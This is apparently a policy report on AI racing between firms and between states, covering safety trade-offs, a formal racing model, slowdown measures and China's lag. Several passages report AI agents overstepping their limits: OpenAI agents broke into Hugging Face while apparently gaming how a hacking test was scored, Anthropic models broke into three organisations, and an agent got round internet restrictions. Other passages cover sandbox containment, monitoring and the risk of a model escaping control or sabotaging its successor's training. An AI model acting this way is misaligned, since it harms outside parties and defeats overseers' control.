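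This is a good argument, and the small size of the public supercomputers supports it. A data centre in Texas is subject to American taxes and courts, and a foreign customer can lose access to it in a day. If the same chips were in Abu Dhabi, the American government would find them much harder to reach. The argument is weaker on availability, because having computers inside the country doesn't give the government a right to use them when it needs them.

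A contract signed in advance can give the government that right without public ownership. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, American airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and receive government business in peacetime. The Pentagon called on 18 of their airliners in August 2021 to help transport evacuees from Afghanistan. A similar contract could reserve part of a data centre for the government. Stargate's founders offered the country a "strategic capability" in their announcement, but they set aside no computing time for the government.

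The argument for capacity on home soil also doesn't favour OpenAI over other US firms. In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus after negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* recounts that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped look for another tenant, reportedly to keep AMD's chips out. Microsoft then took on the neighbouring 900 MW site, so the capacity was still going to be in Texas.

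## Assigning safety risks to the race that causes them

Both races create safety risks, but different people take the decisions. If a laboratory cuts its testing short to beat a competitor, a treaty between governments may not help. If a general rushes a system into service out of fear of another army, consumer law won't. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on choices by the people who build and govern it, so the way to assign a risk is to find the choice. Four questions help:

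1. What is the harm?
2. Which decision made it likelier?
3. Who took that decision?
4. Which rival did they fear, and would they have decided differently without it?

The last question, which rival prompted the decision, is usually the hardest to answer. The best evidence is a statement by the person who made the decision, and the weakest is the timing of a launch. If there is no evidence that a rival influenced the decision, the cause may have been cost, carelessness or an honest mistake. Some harms result from two decisions and can be attributed to both the commercial race and the competition between states.

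### Shortened testing and early release

The best-documented cases belong to the commercial race.

| Decision | Rival | Evidence about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users in February 2023, and it soon threatened some of them | Google | Microsoft's chief executive said he wanted people to know "we made them dance" |
| Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 after its head of AI governance overruled staff who thought it wasn't ready, Bloomberg reported | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google's "code red" over ChatGPT three months earlier |
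| OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, the Washington Post reported | Google | The launch came a day before Google's developer conference |
| OpenAI gave some testers less than a week with o3 in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4, the Financial Times reported | Meta, Google, xAI | People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure |

All the rivals in the table are American. None of these decisions is known to have caused a disaster. OpenAI disputes the criticism, and told the Post that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o and the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process faster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the Financial Times report, calls for automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", backed by occasional deeper studies. That is reasonable if the automated tests find the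 same problems as slower testing would. But one person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Some changes that look like weaker safety rules have causes other than a race. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped covering persuasion, and Fortune (2025) reported that tests for disinformation became voluntary. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company mentioned a competitor in its explanation, so attributing these changes to the commercial race would require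 further evidence.

### Weak internal security

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the standard so that it could meet it. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it had in mind didn't depend on theft.

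If a foreign government did recruit one of those employees, the theft would result from both Anthropic's decision to leave a security gap, perhaps for commercial reasons, and the state's decision to exploit it. Better company security would reduce the risk whatever the state's motive.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said other companies' systems were in a similar state. Competition is one possible reason the industry had left so much security work undone, but another is that AI tools had only recently made such flaws easy to find.

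### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some companies have written the race into their safety policies. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it may then make the change only if it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
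- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still allows it to lower its standards most of the way to that developer's level. The clause applies wherever the other developer is based, so a Chinese open-weight model could trigger it.

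*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. A sensible argument for doing so is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, another company's refusal protects fewer people.

Williams and colleagues reply that this argument holds only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. It is weaker for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous health advice endangers its own users regardless of what other chatbots do. It also fails for loss of control. If two poorly guarded models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 2%.

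The comparison is also hard for outsiders to make. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model needed them, and a competitor would know even less about the model's risks.

Anthropic's policy used to look stricter. Under the old version, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, now promises a delay in only two situations:

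- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait until its own are at least as good.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Anthropic may also rarely have a clear lead, since a model has typically remained the most capable for about seven weeks. The company can still choose to wait, and in November 2026 it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

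Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened, so the change rests on a forecast. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the new version, points out that earlier versions already allowed exceptions if competitors were less careful. That is true, but an exception a company has to invoke is weaker than a general rule.

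It is less clear which rival Anthropic had in mind. City AM's headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, names one, but the policy itself refers to competitors in general, so it does not show that OpenAI was the cause. The change still belongs to the commercial race, judging by who made the decision and whom it concerns.

### Risks from competition between states

The evidence for interstate risks is thinner. Governments have taken several of the decisions that worry researchers, but the worst consequences are still forecasts.

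| Risk | What has happened | What people argue could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Military AI contracts are heavily redacted | Outside experts can't spot dangerous mistakes |
| Theft | A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage in January 2026 | A state runs a stolen model without its safeguards |
| Hasty military use | Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment | Forces rely on systems that fail in combat |
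| Sabotage or pre-emption | Iran damaged data centres in the UAE during a wider conflict | A state attacks a rival's AI project to stop it from gaining a lead |
| Refusal of joint rules | The US and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI in February 2026 | Neither state accepts limits that would make both safer |

The theft case shows why the fourth question matters. The engineer, Linwei Ding, took files about the chips and software in Google's data centres. The jury found that he had meant to benefit China, but he also had a commercial motive, because he had founded a start-up there. Distillation is even easier to misclassify. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, the companies were copying a competitor's product, which is commercial behaviour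 even though it crossed a border.

Hegseth's memo comes closest to a complete attribution. It states the decision and the reason for haste, and a minister signed it, but the attribution still lacks a specific harm. The Iranian strikes did real damage, but Iran was fighting a war rather than trying to stop the UAE from developing better AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, but this is a theory of deterrence rather than an account of past attacks.

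At the February meeting on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want limits but fear that they would restrict themselves more than their adversaries would. His explanation is plausible, though he couldn't speak for Washington or Beijing. The two governments have agreed on narrower matters, including the 2026 hotline for AI incidents, so rival states can still agree on some joint rules.

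Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, expect that any AI race could weaken precautions, including one between a state and a company. A race between states could also raise the chance of war, which they think is unlikely to result directly from a race involving a company. They present these as plausible paths to disaster and don't estimate how likely they are.

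### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors trade safety for speed. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

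A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so

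*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

Every team chooses full safety if *µ*, the importance of skill, is at least *en*, the enmity between teams multiplied by their number. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with more teams or more enmity. A larger *µ* makes disaster less likely because the outcome then depends more on skill, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the chance of disaster for small *µ* is

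1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. The leader can afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. At that level, the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to catch up.

The table applies the formulas with *µ* = 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

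| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages describe the model's behavior and are not forecasts for AI. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, the race is never safer in the table than when all capabilities are public. But this kind of secrecy does reduce the danger when skill matters much more than it does in the table. With two teams, enmity of 1 and *µ* = 4, the chance of disaster is about 8% if teams keep their capabilities secret and 23% if they publish them. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, since the winner is then less likely to be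 a weak team that took risks.

### Which values fit firms and which fit states

More firms than states are racing. Three American laboratories have taken turns holding the record for the best model, and five compete for customers, while the interstate contest is mainly between two governments. Firms also know more about each other, because they publish scores and hire each other's staff. Enmity is probably higher between states, because some officials think a rival state's lead would be a disaster in itself, whereas a laboratory's employees can benefit from a competitor's safe AI.

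The margin Δ, by contrast, suggests that the commercial race is more dangerous. In Mathur's account, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind. Suppose that full precautions would delay the leader by a year. If its closest American rival is three months behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. If its only rival were Chinese, nine months behind and with an enmity of 1, it could maintain 0.75. On these invented numbers, the commercial race is twice as dangerous, even though the enmity is half as great.

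Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if enmity differs between teams. The rival with the smallest Δ/*e* then constrains the leader. In this example, the Chinese rival would put more pressure on the leader than the American one only if its enmity were above 1.5, which would mean it preferred a disaster to an American success.

The model fits both real races imperfectly. It assumes a single winner, but AI companies keep overtaking each other, and a country can benefit from AI built elsewhere. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, which isn't always true.

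### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The harm and the company responsible for the test are clear, but the rival that company was competing against is not.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This explains the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's decision to run the test with the protections it had. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the technical lesson that the company should not have relied only on sandboxing, or isolating the agents from other systems, to contain them. OpenAI now also monitors its models in most settings and keeps frontier training off the live internet.

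That lesson doesn't explain why OpenAI had relied so heavily on one barrier. Commercial pressure is a possible reason, since better protection is expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases. But this doesn't prove that the company went without better protection to keep up with a competitor. Proof would have to come from internal records showing, for example, that managers refused a request for more time because a rival was about to launch.

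Anthropic disclosed a similar failure in July, when it reported that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The same kind of mistake at two competing laboratories is consistent with commercial pressure, but it could also mean that both underestimated what their agents could do. A similar escape at a government testing institute, which has no products to launch, would support the second explanation.

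The incident should therefore be attributed to OpenAI's decisions, with the race as a suspected cause. Better containment would have helped whether or not the race contributed, so regulators needn't settle that question before requiring it.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, give a company more influence over future rules, and protect its name after an accident. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic's policy commits it to a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily to a delay.

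Companies have copied each other's safety practices. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But copying a report takes little effort, and companies have less reason to copy a protection that loses them customers.

Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company has to stay near the front to have any influence. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included its comment that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of its conduct, along with its huge compute deals. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of expensive decisions, including strict filters against biological misuse and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks other considerations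 forced the company to make several of them. Amodei's list shows that a company can make expensive decisions for the sake of safety while competing, but not that competition led it to make them.

A laboratory's commercial reward for preventing harm depends on who would suffer it. A business that loses data to a faulty AI agent can change supplier, so laboratories have a commercial reason to prevent such losses. The victims of a biological attack may never have bought anything from the laboratory whose model helped the attacker, in which case they have no business to take elsewhere. Customers also can't easily tell how well a laboratory tested a model before release, which makes careful testing hard to charge for.

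## Choosing measures that slow the commercial race without losing national position

AI firms find it hard to charge for careful testing, so slowing the commercial race usually takes a rule or an agreement. Whether either would give China the lead, as American officials fear, depends on the measure, because some delays would slow Chinese laboratories too.

| Measure | What it slows | Likely cost against Chinese rivals | Who must agree |
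|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Releases, usually by days or weeks | Very small | One firm, or a government for all firms |
| Fixed release delay | Releases, by months | Less than the delay, if Chinese firms learn from released models | A government, since a firm that waits alone loses customers |
| Limit on compute for development | Growth of capabilities | Roughly three months of lead per halving | A government |
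| Limit on AI-run research | Growth of capabilities | Grows the longer the limit lasts | A government |
| Liability for harm | Risky releases | Small, though Chinese open-weight developers may escape it | Legislators or courts |
| Outside evaluators | Little by themselves | Almost none, unless secrets leak | One firm |
| Antitrust permission to coordinate | Whatever the firms then agree to slow | Depends on their agreement | Congress or the antitrust agencies, then the firms |
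| Agreement between states | Laboratories in both countries | None if both comply, large if one cheats | Washington and Beijing |

### Proposals and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to policy researchers Fist and Khan, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked for the ability to slow down later, but did not say when anyone should. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the letter.

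In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to make the idea more precise. It proposed that the government identify the kinds of AI-run research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to serving customers or safety research. Capabilities could still grow much faster than they do today.

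Dario Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower progress. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he also warned, in a passage that Qian quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

The labs' own pauses were much shorter. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, and in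 November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

These pauses show that a firm can stop for a few weeks without anyone else's consent. They are weak evidence about how much a pause would weaken the country's position, because they were short and other American labs kept working.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The promises cover risk management, so a company could keep all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

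### How much China's progress depends on America

Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average in Epoch AI's data, but this past lag doesn't show how long China would need to catch up if America slowed down. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes the measured lag from the time a laggard needs to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain.

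In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made such a forecast using a calculation by IFP. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

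ChinaTalk describes the full benefit of following as somewhat larger, and compares it to the energy a cyclist saves by riding behind another. For example, Chinese laboratories can buy training data cheaply a few months after American ones paid full price. They can also read published research or steal secrets. Some of these advantages would remain even if nobody could distil a model. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

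The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But a small model learning from a much better one has more room to improve than a laboratory's model that is already close to the frontier.

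Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. The Hindustan Times article cites the view of Saif Khan, who has worked with IFP on the same question, that the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's August report says that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, but this estimate comes from the American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation.

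Events in November provide more direct evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people who told Reuters that Z.ai missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards had made distillation harder. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. But the delay Moonshot expects shows that it depends on foreign computing power.

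### What a cut in compute would cost

Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage amounts to four doublings of compute. If four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25 months. For any ratio *R* of American to Chinese compute, the lead before drafting is

3.25 × log₂ *R* months

Halving American compute reduces *R* from 16 to 8 and the lead from 13 months to 9.75. The effect on the measured lead depends on how much China would gain from drafting. It might still gain 6.5 months, or it might gain less because the American models it copies would be weaker. The table shows both cases, assuming in the second that drafting always closes half the gap.

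| Cut in American compute for development | Lead lost before drafting | Remaining lead if drafting still gains China 6.5 months | Remaining lead if drafting still closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 months | 6.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 1.3 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| 90% | 10.8 months | None | 1.1 months |

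A lasting cut reduces America's lead by this much once, not every year, provided that compute keeps growing at the same rate in both countries. The loss would also appear gradually, since American companies would keep the models they already have. But if America stopped completely, China would keep gaining for as long as the halt lasted. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up.

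America therefore looks able to adopt moderate limits without losing its lead, but not severe ones. AI Futures Project proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave only 5% for improving capabilities, though the project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. If companies now use 60% of their compute to improve capabilities, the rule would cut the useful amount to a sixth and set them back 8.4 months. That is more than today's measured lead, so the policy would work for long only if China gained much less from following behind American companies. The project expects America to speed up again if China is about to overtake it.

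The figure of 3.25 months could easily be wrong. IFP's August report puts the American compute advantage at about 10 times and the lead at about 8 months, which would grow to about 15 months without distillation. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so on those figures each doubling is worth about 4.5 months, and halving compute would shorten the lead by more than 3.25 months.

Faster progress in algorithms would have the opposite effect. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months, depending on how one averages the data. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute would reach today's frontier in 8 to 12 months. A lead in compute would be less valuable, so a country would also lose less by giving some of it up. Both calculations assume that past trends continue,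 and neither would hold if China made a breakthrough that American laboratories couldn't copy.

### Why a six-month release delay may cost less than six months

Suppose a law made every American laboratory wait six months before releasing a finished model. The models on sale would be older, but the laboratories would keep developing new ones during the wait, so their best models would be no worse than without the law.

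Chinese laboratories would also have older models to learn from. Let *p* be the share of the six-month delay that they suffer as a result. Starting from a lead of 6.5 months, and ignoring any time that American companies already hold models back, the two leads become

released models: 6.5 − 6(1 − *p*)

all models, including unreleased ones: 6.5 + 6*p*

| Share of the delay that reaches China (*p*) | Lead of released American models | Lead of all American models |
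|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
| All | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The delay shortens the American lead by the full six months only if Chinese laboratories gain nothing from newer American models, and even then it shortens only the lead in released models. ChinaTalk predicts that release delays would preserve the true gap and might widen it. It also estimates that the gap before any such delay is about two months larger than Epoch's comparison of released models suggests, because American laboratories already hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do.

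During the first months of the adjustment, Chinese laboratories would probably close in on the released American models, because they could keep learning from models already on sale. Public rankings would then show China catching up, even if the best unreleased American models were as far ahead as before. A government that adopted a delay would need confidential test results to measure the real gap, and some patience while the press reported that it was shrinking.

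Theft could undo the advantage. If a company holds a finished model for six months before releasing it, spies have six more months to steal it, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against hostile governments. A delay works better if companies use it to improve their security as well as to test the model.

Blocking distillation would also change the calculation, because China can lose the 6.5 months it gains from distillation only once. If Chinese laboratories lost all of that benefit, the lead would rise to 13 months. A six-month delay would then reduce the lead among released models to 7 months, still slightly more than today. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the tools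 it uses, which are valuable for training a coding model.

A delay shared by all the American AI companies does each of them much less commercial harm than delaying alone. The record for the most capable model changes hands so often that a company waiting six months alone would probably miss its chance to hold it. If they all wait, their order hardly changes. Some customers might switch to Chinese models, but most of the lost revenue need not go to Chinese companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

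However, delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the laboratory can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. The most dangerous systems would improve just as quickly, and the public would know less about them. A delay helps with misuse by customers but does little about a model that escapes during training.

### Limits on AI-run research

AI Futures Project suggests a rule allowing companies to use a model for internal AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might then get a model before the company's researchers could use it for that work. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training.

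This measure could reduce the American lead more than a cut in compute would, because it affects the speed of progress. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled as AI took over more research. If a complete ban on AI-run research undid that doubling, American progress would fall to half its present speed. If China kept its own speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month, and a 6.5-month lead would last 13 months. The nine-month rule would reduce the lead less, since older models can also help with research, and China would progress more slowly with fewer new American models to learn from.

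METR's estimate is uncertain. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and IFP found no recent acceleration in Epoch AI's independent tests as of August. If AI-run research turns out to add little, limiting it would sacrifice little, which is one reason sceptics might accept the rule.

### Evaluators, liability and antitrust

Limits on compute or research are effective only if someone can check what happens inside a company. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, which slows the company little. But voluntary access proved weak in the November assessment. Before METR could reach a conclusion, according to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. A compute rule would depend on that check, so the evaluators would need a legal right to carry it out.

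Liability lets companies keep moving fast if they can pay for the damage. It works best for ordinary harm, such as an AI agent destroying a customer's files. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and so has too little reason to prevent larger losses. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers could price the risk. Foreign companies that sell in the United States can also be sued there, but American courts may be unable to reach a Chinese developer that only publishes a model for download.

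Antitrust permission is useful for narrow cooperation between AI companies. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. IFP wants clearer legal protection for such sharing, and objects that a bill in Congress would let companies use the protection only as a defence once they had been sued.

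Permission to share warnings about attackers wouldn't let competitors agree to delay their products. Such an agreement would reduce competition, and outsiders could hardly tell whether its purpose was safety or profit. If the government thinks a delay is necessary, it can impose the same delay on every firm, including newcomers, without asking the market leaders to negotiate it.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

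Trump objects that America leads China and should keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters in September, according to TechRadar. In a clip played by Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China is trailing substantially. If Bessent is right, America has some time to spend on safety. Trump's objection is strong against a long halt by America alone, but a few weeks of testing would use up only a small part of even a six-month lead.

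According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks argued that Kimi K3 showed America couldn't risk slowing down with excessive regulation. The article's figures support him on the trend, since Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025, and its 2026 estimate is shorter. But IFP notes that, by the White House's own account, Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia's best chips, rented in Thailand. Slower American regulation would not have prevented that, but a rule on chip rental might have.

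Senator Ted Cruz objects to the burden of European-style rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the safety rules actually under discussion would cost only about 1–2%. If that means 2% of compute, the loss would be 0.1 months, or about three days, according to the table above. The blog supports such rules, and its estimate leaves out badly written ones that delay products for months. Legislators can guard against such delays by setting a deadline for the regulator to respond. IFP also argues for acting early on political grounds, because if a serious accident happens first, frightened voters may demand something much more expensive, such as a ban on data centres.

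Beijing objects to the motive behind the September calls for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to them by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei had given him grounds for suspicion, because his essay calling for a slowdown also called for tighter chip controls to widen the American lead. American domestic rules would work whether or not Beijing trusted Amodei, but a treaty would be harder, because China would have little reason to accept equal limits if it expected them to preserve its disadvantage.

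### What needs China's consent, and what chip controls can buy

The United States can adopt every measure in the first table except the last without asking China. China may also restrict its own laboratories for its own reasons, as it did when it made Baidu wait for approval to release its chatbot. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will do so again once a Chinese laboratory builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The same fear of attacks that led Washington to intervene would be enough for Beijing to act without a treaty.

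A slowdown that has to last longer than the American lead needs China's consent. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic measures can gain about a year at most, and international ones several years or even decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that making advanced AI safe could take decades, so they want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. If it does take decades, the slowdown would have to outlast any plausible American lead.

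Such an agreement would need ways to detect hidden data centres and check what known ones are doing. Smaller agreements need less trust. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's list, which starts with bans on certain dangerous uses, followed by shared testing, a global standards body and finally limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks a general limit on AI progress would be much harder to agree on, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

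Chip controls could give domestic rules more room in the meantime. If they halved China's compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 16 to 32, adding 3.25 months to the American lead. The United States could then halve its own compute for development and return to its original lead. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the American compute advantage to well over 100 times. By ChinaTalk's measure, a 100-fold advantage would mean a lead of about 22 months, before accounting for drafting.

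Export controls would need to work before domestic limits on compute eliminated the existing American lead. Amodei expects the controls to widen the gap over the next three to five years, but the domestic limits could take effect within months. Even with the controls, China would keep the chips it already has, and Huawei would gain customers. The Council on Foreign Relations still sees cutting off compute as the best response to distillation as well, because a laboratory that has copied American outputs needs chips to finish training and serve its users.

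A larger lead will give developers more time for safety work only if the government is willing to use the lead to slow down. Qian suspects that Washington would treat any lead as too small and keep tightening controls without slowing down. Congress could guard against this by passing a law that requires a slowdown once the lead is large enough. The law could, for example, halve the compute available for developing frontier models whenever the measured lead exceeded six months, and lift the limit if the lead fell below three months. The measurement would have to include unreleased models, because otherwise delaying a release could be enough to make the lead appear to shrink and lift the limit.

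## Preparing for an AI investment downturn

A fall in investment could slow the commercial race without any law or treaty, though nobody would control when it came or which laboratories it hit. Investors went through a limited downturn in late 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that between 6 October and 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 17.9%. By 1 December Nvidia had recovered to about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic had briefly traded below its listing price of $83 and was now above $110. The recovery faded the next day, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich* (2026). This was a sharp correction rather than a crash, since the S&P 500, a broader index,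 was still up about 8% for the year.

Investors had several reasons to sell, and the differences between them matter to governments. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), an analyst at the bank MUFG blames rising interest rates, which make data centres harder to finance. That kind of shock slows the growth of AI. But the IMF sees growing evidence that AI may need less investment than expected, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If shares fell because good models had become cheap to build, investors would lose money while the countries that use AI gained.

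### How a downturn would reach governments

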